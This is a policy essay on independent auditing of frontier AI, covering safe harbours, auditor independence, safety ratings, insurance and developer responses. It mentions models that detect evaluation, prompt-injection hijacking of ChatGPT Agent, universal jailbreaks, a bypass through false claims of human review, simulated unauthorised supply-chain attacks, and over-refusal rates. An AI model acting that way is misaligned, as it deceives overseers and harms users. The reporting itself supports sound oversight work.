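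A government may have reason to be lenient if it wants national companies to beat foreign rivals or depends on their models for defence. Ministers can redirect a government institute's work or keep embarrassing results secret. Government testers are best suited to dangerous subjects that require secrecy, and are less convincing to the public when the government wants a product to succeed.

Outside researchers who do not ask for permission have the most freedom. The company they audit does not choose or pay them and cannot veto their reports. They also see the product as an ordinary user does, which helps when testing how the company detects misuse, because a specially approved account may be treated differently. For instance, they can check whether the company notices someone who splits a harmful task among several accounts.

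The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows how valuable such work can be. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of two Volkswagen diesel cars on ordinary roads, in a study commissioned by an environmental nonprofit. The cars emitted up to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, although the same models had passed the official laboratory tests. Their software had detected when the cars were being tested and reduced emissions only then. AI models that detect when they are being evaluated present a similar problem, and a researcher who looks like an ordinary customer may be more likely to catch them.

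Outsiders would miss many of the problems that an invited auditor could find inside the company. They may also break the company's terms of service by trying to make a model misbehave, even if they intend to report the fault. The company can then close their accounts or threaten to sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections for researchers. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension. Both are necessary, because a researcher protected from lawsuits still cannot finish the work if their account is suspended.

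Developers could make these promises today, as many software companies already do for people who report security flaws. Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers to add protection too, but only for researchers who disclose responsibly, don't steal or misuse sensitive data and otherwise obey the law. It is hard to tell an honest tester from a criminal during a test, because both may send the same requests. Registering in advance would help, but it could reveal the test to the company. An independent body could hold the register and confirm a researcher's identity only if a dispute arose.

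Invited auditors face a different legal problem. A developer might sue over a report that lowered its share price, and fear of this could make auditors too gentle. A victim might also sue an auditor who had approved a product that later caused harm. That risk could make auditors more careful, but it could also lead them to avoid the riskiest systems, where an audit would be most useful. Brundage and colleagues therefore support limited protection for auditors who follow good practice, provided that somebody remains responsible for the harm.

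The strongest arrangement for a frontier developer would probably combine a private team inside the company, a government institute for the most dangerous subjects, and protected outsiders to catch what the other two miss. Protection for outsiders would be the cheapest of the three for a country to add. Outsiders could not replace auditors who have inside access, but they would make it riskier for a company to rely on a friendly auditor.

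### The shortage of experts without ties

Every proposal for independent auditing assumes there are enough qualified auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that organisations specialising in outside safety evaluations of frontier AI had only a few hundred full-time staff in total, including those at government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50, and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. The Frontier Model Forum also reports that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, though its members have an interest in keeping the list of acceptable auditors short.

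Many of the people best qualified to audit AI systems have worked for a developer and own shares in it, which may be difficult to sell if the company is private. Excluding all of these people could leave auditors without the knowledge to understand the systems they examine, but including them could mean that people audit companies where they have friends and own shares.

Brundage and colleagues suggest different rules for different roles. A lead auditor should not directly own shares in the audited company, and anyone else on the team who does should disclose it. A recent employee of the company could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, such as whether a monitoring system records what the company claims, without deciding the overall conclusion. The lead auditor could, however, become a figurehead while the former employee does the real work. Having the lead auditor personally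 sign the findings would discourage this, and research on financial audits suggests that such signatures improve audit quality.

Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits, are needed in both directions. Someone who has just left a developer may have to judge a former colleague's decisions, and someone who hopes to join one may avoid offending it. But new models appear every few months, so a researcher who spends two years away from frontier models loses much of their expertise, and a ban on joining developers afterwards could deter good people from becoming auditors. Auditing would lose fewer experts under a shorter ban covering only the company concerned, combined with a public register of past jobs and shareholdings.

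Universities are the most obvious place to find more auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose training professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students to work on audits part-time. Some academics also take developers' money or hope to work for them, so they would need to make the same disclosures. Accounting and security firms could supply people who know how to check documents and interview staff, so that the scarce AI specialists could concentrate on the models.

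Even so, Fathom quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, as saying that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" while the field is so undeveloped. If the six signatories insisted on auditors with no ties, they might not find enough by 31 December. Without needing more experts, they could still publish each auditor's ties, keep people with shares out of the lead role and let the board committee hire the auditors.

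## Whether users and buyers act on safety information

An accurate report from an independent auditor affects customers only if somebody chooses differently after reading it. Parents, hospital purchasing departments and insurers make different kinds of decisions, so a report that suits one may be useless to the others.

### What each group has to decide

People can use an audit to choose between chatbots or decide what to use one for. Someone who learns that a chatbot often invents dosages might stop asking it about medicines but still let it plan a holiday. Parents can also use an audit to decide whether a child may use a product. Few of these people will read a long report about a free app, so they need a short verdict where they choose, such as on the download page. The verdict should cover the intended use and user, since a chatbot that is safe for most adults may be unsafe for a lonely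 thirteen-year-old.

A business can pay somebody to read the whole report. It may also be able to buy a flawed product and restrict how it is used. If an audit shows that an AI agent sometimes deletes the wrong files, for example, the business can require a person to approve every deletion. An insurer needs to estimate how much the product's failures will cost, even if it doesn't use the product itself.

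| Who decides | What an audit could change | Most useful form of result |
|---|---|---|
| Individual or parent | Which product to use, for what, and with which settings | A short rating for a specific use, shown where people choose |
| Business | Which supplier to choose, what the system may do without approval, and the contract terms | A report naming the version tested, the failures found and anything left out |
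| Public body | The same, plus the minimum requirements for all bidders | Findings against published criteria |
| Insurer | Whether to offer cover, at what price and with which exclusions | Consistent measurements to compare with later claims |

### Four conditions for information to work

To act on safety information, users and buyers have to notice it before choosing, understand it, and find it relevant to the choice. They also need an alternative to switch to.

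AI products can easily fail the last condition. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, has rated Google's AI search an unacceptable risk to children. A family can delete a chatbot app more easily than it can avoid a feature inside a search engine that a child uses for homework. Employees often have to use the assistant their company has bought. Sometimes every product of a type does badly. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) rated the whole category "unacceptable", though parents who trust that rating can still buy an ordinary toy.

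The conditions are easier to meet when one person chooses for many. If a school district's purchasing officer reads an audit and rejects an unsafe AI tutor, 30,000 pupils may benefit without having heard of the audit. Safety ratings could therefore still be useful to customers even if most individuals ignore them.

### The dispute over restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known evidence that customers respond to safety ratings comes from restaurants. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors had been checking restaurants for years, but restaurants didn't have to show customers the results.

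Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used inspection records, tax data and hospital admissions to study the effects of restaurant hygiene grades. They estimated that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Before grading began, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A grade brought in about 5 percent more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent.

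The hospital figures mattered because inspectors might have become more generous once a low grade could damage a business. If fewer people were falling ill, kitchens had probably become cleaner. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61 percent of the debates it identified.

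Ho and colleagues had also accepted the finding until they began planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in the Seattle area. They realised that even a 20 percent effect would be hard to detect, because hospital admissions for foodborne illness are rare and rise sharply with each outbreak. They went back to the Los Angeles data, extended the hospital records from 5 years to 26, and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are much more common than admissions.

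The longer records show a large salmonella outbreak across Southern California, which peaked in the mid-1990s and was fading when Los Angeles began grading restaurants in 1998. Its main source appears to have been a single egg ranch. In Los Angeles, reported salmonella fell from 25.2 cases per 100,000 people in 1994 to 11.8 in 1999. In neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, it fell from 24.8 to 11.0. In 1998 alone, the rate fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles and 40 percent in Orange County.

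Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of Southern California as if those counties had also introduced grades in 1998, which none had. The method still produced apparent falls in hospital admissions of about 24 to 27 percent, the same as in the researchers' reconstruction of the Los Angeles result.

Ho and colleagues also found a flaw in the original statistical model, which used other digestive illnesses as a comparison. The model relied on the assumption that these and foodborne illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. In fact, foodborne illnesses were falling while the others were rising. When they corrected this and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the estimated effect of compulsory grades was zero.

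The grades may still have affected illness. The estimate has a standard error of 0.10 on a logarithmic scale, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 18 percent to a rise of about 22 percent. The analysis could easily have missed a real fall of 10 percent. In a working-paper version, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that their improved methods could miss even substantial effects.

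In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. They showed that admissions had fallen sharply in Los Angeles compared with central and Northern California, but accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might also have improved hygiene in nearby counties. Restaurant chains, for example, could have raised their standards across the region. But such spillovers can't explain why salmonella began falling before 1998, and Ho and colleagues found no significant evidence of them. The outbreak better explains most of the fall.

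Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the finding about revenue, so it still stands. It suggests that customers respond to a simple grade in a restaurant window, though revenue differed by only 5 percent, so most of them probably ate where they would have eaten anyway. The rise in inspection scores also stands, but it is harder to interpret. Without the hospital result, Jin and Leslie no longer have their main evidence that scores rose because kitchens became cleaner and not just because inspectors became more generous.

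Restaurants are also a favourable case for safety ratings. People eat out often, see the grade just before they choose, and can usually find another restaurant nearby. Ratings may have less effect where the choice is harder. Ho and colleagues cite research in which nursing-home report cards led patients to choose better-rated homes only to a "minimal" extent. They also cite a study in which school grades affected house prices at first, but less over time because the grades fluctuated so much. AI ratings could lose influence in the same way if a product's grade changed with every update.

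### Making people notice and understand a rating

Later studies of restaurants show that where a rating appears can matter as much as whether it is public. Dai and Luca (2020) worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to post hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. A conference version of their paper, *Digitizing Disclosure*, reports that this reduced purchase intentions by 12 percent for low-scoring restaurants, compared with higher-scoring ones. When the researchers added a prominent alert for low scorers only, purchase intentions fell by a further 9 percent.

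Louisville, Kentucky, already published restaurant hygiene scores on its website when it announced in 2013 that they would also appear on Yelp. *The Effect of Information Salience on Product Quality* (Makofske, 2020) estimates that inspectors then deducted 9 to 14 percent fewer points from independent restaurants. The restaurants seem to have expected customers who had missed the scores on the city's website to notice them on Yelp.

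An audit report on an auditor's website is much like Louisville's scores before Yelp displayed them. More people would see the findings if app stores showed them next to the download button, or if companies showed them in the menu staff use to choose an AI model. The San Francisco result also suggests that a warning on the worst products could have an effect that a score on every product would not.

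A rating that people notice is of little use if they misread it. A diner who sees a hygiene score of 82 may not know whether it is typical or alarming. *The Costs of Ambiguous Information Disclosure*, a study of hygiene scores on Yelp across the United States, warns that well-meant online disclosure often has unintended consequences and that simplified cues are prone to ambiguity. Kim and Martin (2021), in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, point out that little is known about what people learn from regulators' ratings, although many industries use them. AI ratings can be just as confusing. For example, AILuminate's "Good" grade means that a system is competitive with similar systems. Before publishing a rating, an auditor could show it to a few hundred ordinary users and ask them what they think it covers.

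### Company ratings from public information

People who want to compare AI companies can consult the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Institute staff collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

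| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- |

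The overall grade rates the company, while most customers want to know about a product. Only four of the 37 indicators are scores on safety benchmarks. Others include whether the company has a published strategy for preventing catastrophe and whether it answered the institute's own survey. These may matter a lot to someone deciding which company deserves support, but they are little help in working out which chatbot is least likely to mislead a patient. A customer who cares mainly about present harms might also rank the companies differently, since Meta is ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall but behind both on current harms. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

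The index also depends heavily on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify their claims, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and struggles to tell a company that is doing little about safety from one that is publishing little. It can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely reveal it. The institute also keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed on Anthropic's C+ or it is the average of, say, a B+ and a D+. An auditor with inside access could fill some of these gaps.

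SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, focuses on companies' safety frameworks. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI scored the frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0 percent for a principle the framework did not mention to 100 percent for one the company had implemented in an exemplary way. In July 2025, Anthropic came first with only 35 percent, and xAI scored 18 percent. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. Like the index, these scores rest mainly on what companies publish.

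The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks, although the institute's experts did the scoring themselves. A misleading company document could therefore raise that company's score in both ratings, so agreement between them should not be treated as two separate pieces of evidence.

### Reviews that test the product

Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that the organisation's researchers test AI products by posing as teenagers with different personalities, some of them vulnerable or provocative, and holding both short and long conversations. Where possible, they use accounts set up for young people with the protections switched on. They finish the review whether or not the company cooperates, and the company can correct facts before publication but not edit the findings.

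The reviewers give the product one of five risk ratings, from "minimal" to "unacceptable", based on the likelihood and severity of each harm. A severe harm that they consider unlikely still counts as "high" risk, and a more likely one counts as "unacceptable". Good performance elsewhere cannot offset a severe failure. This makes the rating more useful to a worried parent than an average would be, because a chatbot's excellent help with homework does not make up for encouraging self-harm.

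Even an app that meets this standard can miss some young people in crisis. The standard currently requires a chatbot to recognise at least 95 percent of clear statements that a young person is in crisis. If 1,000 teenagers made such statements, a chatbot that only just met the minimum would miss about 50 of them. Parents may reasonably accept that risk when an app has few alternatives, but they need to know that it exists.

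Common Sense Media had rated Claude "moderate" risk, ChatGPT-5 and Google's Gemini product for schools "high" risk, and xAI's Grok "unacceptable" by May 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) also rated the use of chatbots for that purpose "unacceptable". A parent could act on this rating without switching chatbots, by telling a teenager to use the current one for schoolwork but to take emotional problems to a person.

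Ratings can change considerably. Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024) reported that in August 2024 Common Sense Media described Claude as "minimal risk" and praised Anthropic for being clear about its principles and limitations. The later "moderate" rating might reflect changes in Claude, in the tests or in what the reviewers expect. A parent who remembers the first rating would be wrong about the current one, so each rating needs a date and an explanation of what has changed.

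Common Sense Media's new Youth AI Safety Institute has run this work since May 2026. KRDO reported that the institute would start with $20 million a year. Its funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest, and the organisation says they have no say in its research. Anthropic's product had the mildest of the four ratings and OpenAI's had one of the harsher ones. However, Common Sense Media had given these ratings by about the time the institute launched, so they are little evidence of whether the new money will influence later reviews.

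The institute models its approach on independent crash-test ratings for cars. The Tech Policy Press opinion piece *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* credits such ratings with showing buyers which cars are safe and encouraging manufacturers to improve them. That is plausible, but new laws and better technology also made cars safer over the same decades, so the improvement alone doesn't show how much buyers responded to the ratings. The comparison is also limited because a company can change a chatbot overnight, while a crash-tested car stays much the same after it is sold.

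### Whether a seal creates too much trust

A seal of approval is easy to notice, but people may assume it covers more than it does. Suppose an auditor checks that an AI assistant keeps customers' data private, and the supplier puts a seal marked "independently audited" on its website. A customer may conclude that the assistant also gives sound financial advice, although nobody tested its advice. Desai warns that customers might similarly mistake limited findings in business reports for a broader endorsement.

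In principle, an accurate seal could increase the total harm. For example, an assistant might cause ten harmful failures per million uses, six of them of a type that an audit covers. If the supplier fixes three of those six and earns a seal, the rate falls to seven per million. If people then use the assistant 50 percent more because of the seal, it will cause 10.5 failures for every ten it caused before.

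Whether the seal leaves people worse off overall depends on what the extra users would have done without it. If they would have used a rival product that fails twelve times per million uses, their half a million uses would have caused six failures instead of 3.5. The seal would then have reduced total harm, even though it increased the harm caused by the audited product.

In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, even incomplete accuracy labels helped people avoid bad systems. But the experiment does not settle the worry about seals, which concerns qualities that nobody checked, because participants were choosing systems on the quality that the labels described.

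Researchers could test this more directly by giving people the same AI system with no seal, a plain seal, or a seal that states its limits, and measuring how often they relied on the system for tasks outside the audit. If the plain seal increased reliance for these tasks and the detailed one did not, auditors would have a good reason to ban plain seals. Asking people how much they trust the system would be less informative, since their answers may not match how much they rely on it.

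Auditors can reduce the risk in the meantime by controlling the wording suppliers use. A seal could read "tested for leaks of customer data, version 3.2, valid until March", with a link to the failures the auditor found. Suppliers may resist this because it is less attractive in an advertisement than "audited for safety", but auditors could make the wording a condition of using their name.

### AIUC-1 and other evidence for businesses

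Business buyers already use audits to choose software. Large companies commonly ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on how the supplier protects customers' data and keeps its service secure. The more demanding type covers whether the supplier's controls worked over several months, not just whether they looked sound on one day. But an ordinary SOC 2 report isn't designed to show how an AI agent behaves when someone tries to trick it.

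The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, have therefore paired SOC 2 with certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. According to Desai, the joint service combines established methods of checking controls with technical tests of the agents, and assessors repeat these tests every quarter as risks change.

For the clinic that wants AI to draft letters to patients, the SOC 2 report could show whether the supplier limits which of its employees can open patients' records, and the technical tests could show whether a stranger can get the agent to reveal those records. Neither would necessarily show much about the developer of the underlying model, such as whether its managers ignored warnings before releasing the model. If the supplier built its agent on another company's model, the clinic may need evidence about both companies.

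Quarterly retesting is a clear improvement on an annual certificate, but if a supplier changes its agent the day after a test, almost three months may pass before anyone tests the new version. If changes come at random times, the average wait for a test is about six and a half weeks. A buyer could reduce this risk by requiring the supplier, in the contract, to report major changes and to retest the agent before giving it new powers.

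Desai argues that executives need to know who did the assessment, whether the assessors had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. Desai's company, Schellman, sells such assessments, but these are sensible questions to ask any assessor. Buyers who ask them will learn much more than those who only check for a certificate.

Other services rate AI systems for businesses more cheaply. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, oversees RiskRubric, which scores the risks of AI models and now also of agents and the software that connects them to other tools. RiskRubric originally used a single testing program but will now let several partners run their own under a common method. This should let it cover more products, but buyers will need evidence that two partners would give the same product similar scores.

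*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 2 December that a new tracker had found large safety differences between leading models acting as agents. Models with downloadable weights did worst. The larger the differences, the more businesses have to gain from comparing products before they buy. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers also has to provide many of the safeguards that a developer would otherwise operate, so such results are a warning about how much work that will take.

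There is little direct evidence on how often businesses reject an AI product because of an audit. The widespread demand for SOC 2 reports suggests that buyers act on audit reports when checking them is a routine part of purchasing. However, a purchasing department that only wants a document for its files may treat a poor report the same as a good one. Companies could avoid this by deciding in advance which findings would rule a product out and which would require extra safeguards.

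### Public bodies that buy AI

A government can make an audit a condition of bidding for a contract. Suppliers then have a reason to pay for one even if no individual official would have asked to see it. Brundage and colleagues recommend building audits of frontier AI into public purchasing, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence.

An audit requirement has to match the risk and the size of the market. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at AAL-1, the lowest of the assurance levels they describe, costs at least $300,000. Requiring one for a single $200,000 contract would make no sense. If 100 public bodies relied on the same $300,000 audit, it would cost them $3,000 each. They could share the general findings about the model and pay separately for tests of how each of them uses it. Desai warns that smaller developers could disappear from the market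 if only the largest companies can afford an assessment.

Public bodies may also need to see more of an audit report than the public does. Brundage and colleagues want every report to use a standard structure covering its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report, while outsiders could read a summary or a redacted version. A hospital buying a diagnostic system would usually be treated as an outsider. It could ask for confidential access to the parts that affect patients, and a large health service would have enough bargaining power to insist.

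### Insurers

Insurers have a stronger reason than most customers to distinguish safe AI systems from dangerous ones. Suppose that half of the businesses seeking cover for their AI agents have a 1 percent chance of a $500,000 claim each year, and the other half have a 3 percent chance. Expected claims are $5,000 a year for each safer business and $15,000 for each riskier one. An insurer that can't tell them apart might charge everyone $10,000, plus its own costs. The safer businesses may then find cover too expensive and leave, as owners of good cars do in Akerlof's model of the used car market. If they all left, the insurer would lose an average of $5,000 a year on each remaining customer.

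An audit that separated the two groups would let the insurer offer each a suitable price. The insurer could also refuse to cover agents with serious faults, exclude particular uses, or require a business to fix a problem first. Businesses might then respond to the audit without reading it, because it would affect their premium.

Insurers can also avoid the problem by excluding AI from their policies. Some have asked for decisions on such exclusions, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject them quickly. They also suggest that governments buy from frontier AI companies only if those companies have insurance that explicitly covers AI-related risks. Developers would then need to satisfy an insurer, which would probably want an audit. Two of the paper's co-authors work for AIUC, which would benefit from this demand, but the proposal also has a sound economic rationale.

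Its success depends on whether audit results predict claims, which nobody can establish without records of both. In the example above, an insurer would need to follow about 770 businesses in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between them with an ordinary statistical test. By then, suppliers would have changed many of the agents. The insurer would learn even less about rare disasters, because it might see none for years and then lose more in a day than it had collected in premiums.

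Insurers could learn faster by pooling their claims records, along with the audit results and version of the system involved. Auditors could use the same records to find out which tests predict real losses and drop the rest.

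## Whether audits change what developers do

Customers and insurers can reward a developer for being safe only if they pay attention. A developer may also respond to an audit for reasons that have little to do with sales, some of which apply even if nobody outside the company reads the report.

### Why a developer might respond

Developers change what they do after an audit most simply because the auditor finds a fault they missed. A company's staff may spend months testing a chatbot with the same few ideas about how criminals behave, and an outsider with different ideas may get past the safeguards in an afternoon. A developer that wants a safe product will fix the fault without any threat.

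An audit can also give a company's own safety staff more influence. A manager with a deadline may overrule an engineer who wants to delay a launch, but that is harder to do when the board is about to read an outside report describing the same problem. There is little direct evidence of this effect in AI companies, and the nearest evidence comes from tax audits. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) cites research from Australia and Malaysia in which auditors examined how companies prepared their tax documents as well as the figures they submitted. The companies later paid more of their taxes and felt less intimidated by the auditors. However, most AI auditors can't impose penalties as a tax authority can.

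Some developers may act because they fear bad publicity or lost sales, provided that outsiders can learn what the auditor found.

Legal liability could push developers to fix the faults an audit finds, or deter them from having an audit at all. Suppose an auditor warns a company in writing that its chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm, and the company does nothing. If a user then dies, the family's lawyers can use the warning to show that the company knew. This gives the company a strong reason to fix the fault, but it also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise the company against commissioning the audit. The company would not have that choice if the law required audits.

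### The face-analysis audits

The clearest evidence that bad publicity can change an AI product comes from software that guesses whether a face in a photograph is male or female. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with men. They sent the companies their paper in December, without naming the companies in it, and published the results with the names in February 2018.

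*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates among the groups tested.

| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
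| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

IBM released a new version about two months after receiving the paper, and the other two companies took about six months. Most of the improvement was for darker-skinned women, whose error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, so the audit probably prompted or at least hastened the changes.

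The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had tested their products in 2017 and they might have improved just as much from a worse start. Amazon's later results are more informative. After the second audit named it, Amazon released a new version, and in October 2019 Raji, Gebru and colleagues found a gap of only 0.5 points. They used a different set of photographs, of 80 celebrities, but these were not simply easier, since Clarifai, which no previous audit had covered, had a gap of 19.1 points on them.

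The companies may have fixed only what the auditors measured. When Raji and colleagues tested how well the products guessed people's ages, the gap was more than 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon. Guessing age is harder, and there was no earlier measurement for comparison, so the companies may have tried to close this gap and failed. But a customer who had heard that Microsoft "fixed the bias" would have been wrong about a product it was still selling.

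Making a product more accurate may also leave more basic objections to its use unanswered. Campaigners and shareholders used the first audit to argue that Amazon should stop selling face recognition to the police. In June 2020, during protests over racial injustice in the United States, IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the technology to the police, at least for a time. The audits supplied some of the evidence, but the protests seem to have forced the companies' decisions.

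### What government testers found and developers fixed

Government testing of current AI systems is usually more private. The developer volunteers for testing, the testers report faults directly to its engineers, and the public gets a summary later. The UK's AI Security Institute says its purpose is to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers make their systems more secure.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's staff at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless. They then combined the flaws with hidden instructions that hijacked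 the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen the product before release but found these flaws by testing the released version, so some users could have been exposed before the fix.

The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards for many different forbidden requests. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed its software, corrected how it enforced its rules and retrained some of its filters. One group of faults had let harmful material in or out of the system without triggering any checks.

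OpenAI's own testing programme and other outside partners had spent more than 5,000 hours on these biological safeguards, so the government testers were adding to a large effort. OpenAI also gave them help that a criminal would lack, by letting them read its monitoring software's reasoning and switching off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Some of the faults would have been much harder to find without this help, so fixing them may have prevented less harm than the number of reports suggests.

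Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the filters around Claude, before and after release. Testers got past early versions by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, which Anthropic could patch quite easily. Another attack disguised harmful conversations so well that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. The redesign is stronger evidence of a lasting change than the patch, because attackers can often get around a patch by varying the attack.

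Both accounts come from the developers, who had an incentive to choose flattering examples. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that experts needed about 40 times as much effort to defeat one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier. Developers can therefore make safeguards much harder to defeat, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from outside testing. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

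### What outsiders cannot check

The UK institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't confirm that the final version worked because the version it received was configured incorrectly. Readers can be fairly confident that the safeguards had a fault and that OpenAI responded, but they have only OpenAI's word that the updates worked.

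The security company Penligent reports that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch. Penligent says that OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but that the institute expected to find similar ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published when the company released the model in September, reports more positive results. Four private organisations tried to jailbreak Astra and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria. To count, a jailbreak had to work for a meaningful range of forbidden requests and leave the model able to do the harmful task well. These criteria are sensible for identifying the worst attacks, but testers may still have got some harmful answers. SecureBio, testing separately, found that Astra refused 82.9 percent of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also wrongly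 refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from about 1 percent.

OpenAI also reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at respecting security boundaries. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Both findings could be true, since Astra may be better behaved in general but worse in this situation. A result published after release can't affect the decision to release, but it can still lead to repairs.

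Outsiders rarely learn how many faults a developer decided not to fix, or whether a serious finding would have delayed a launch. A developer could disclose the unfixed faults by publishing the assessors' recommendations with its response to each. OpenAI did something close to this for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, by recording which recommendations it had adopted and explaining why it had rejected the others.

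### What developers say outside assessment is for

The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, describes three main jobs for outside assessors: checking the developer's own work, testing the system with different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports mainly do the first job, and the UK institute's attempts to defeat safeguards do the second. For the third, OpenAI asked biologists to try their own scenarios on a version of GPT-5 without the usual refusals. The biologists judged how much it would help an expert like themselves and how much a novice.

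An assessor can check the developer's work by repeating its tests, examining whether the tests measure the right thing, or following the argument from the results to the conclusion. The Forum says that repeating tests often exposes mistakes, such as a biased scoring method or a result that changes when someone slightly rewords the question. It adds that repeating them is expensive and often needs a nearly identical copy of the model and a complete record of the original procedure. The Forum therefore expects assessors to concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. This is a reasonable use of scarce experts, provided that the assessor chooses which results to check.

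The assessments the Forum describes serve developers more than they check them. The Forum says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal work, that developers may choose when to use them and how deep they go, and that assessors should see only the minimum information they need. It explicitly excludes regulatory compliance and broader auditing. Assessments on these terms can improve a product, as the government tests did, but they give a reluctant developer little reason to have a serious audit.

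### Why a safe developer might volunteer

In theory, competition could persuade even reluctant developers to volunteer for audits. Suppose the systems of five developers would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 for safety in an honest audit. Each developer knows its own score. Buyers know the five scores but not which developer has which. They will pay more for safety, and they assume that any developer that stays silent has the average score of the silent group. Audits are free.

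If no developer publishes its results, buyers assume that each one scored 50, the average. The developers that scored 90 and 70 gain by publishing, so they do. This lowers the average score of the rest, which gives the developer with the next-highest score a reason to publish.

| Silent developers | What buyers assume about each | Who gains by disclosing |
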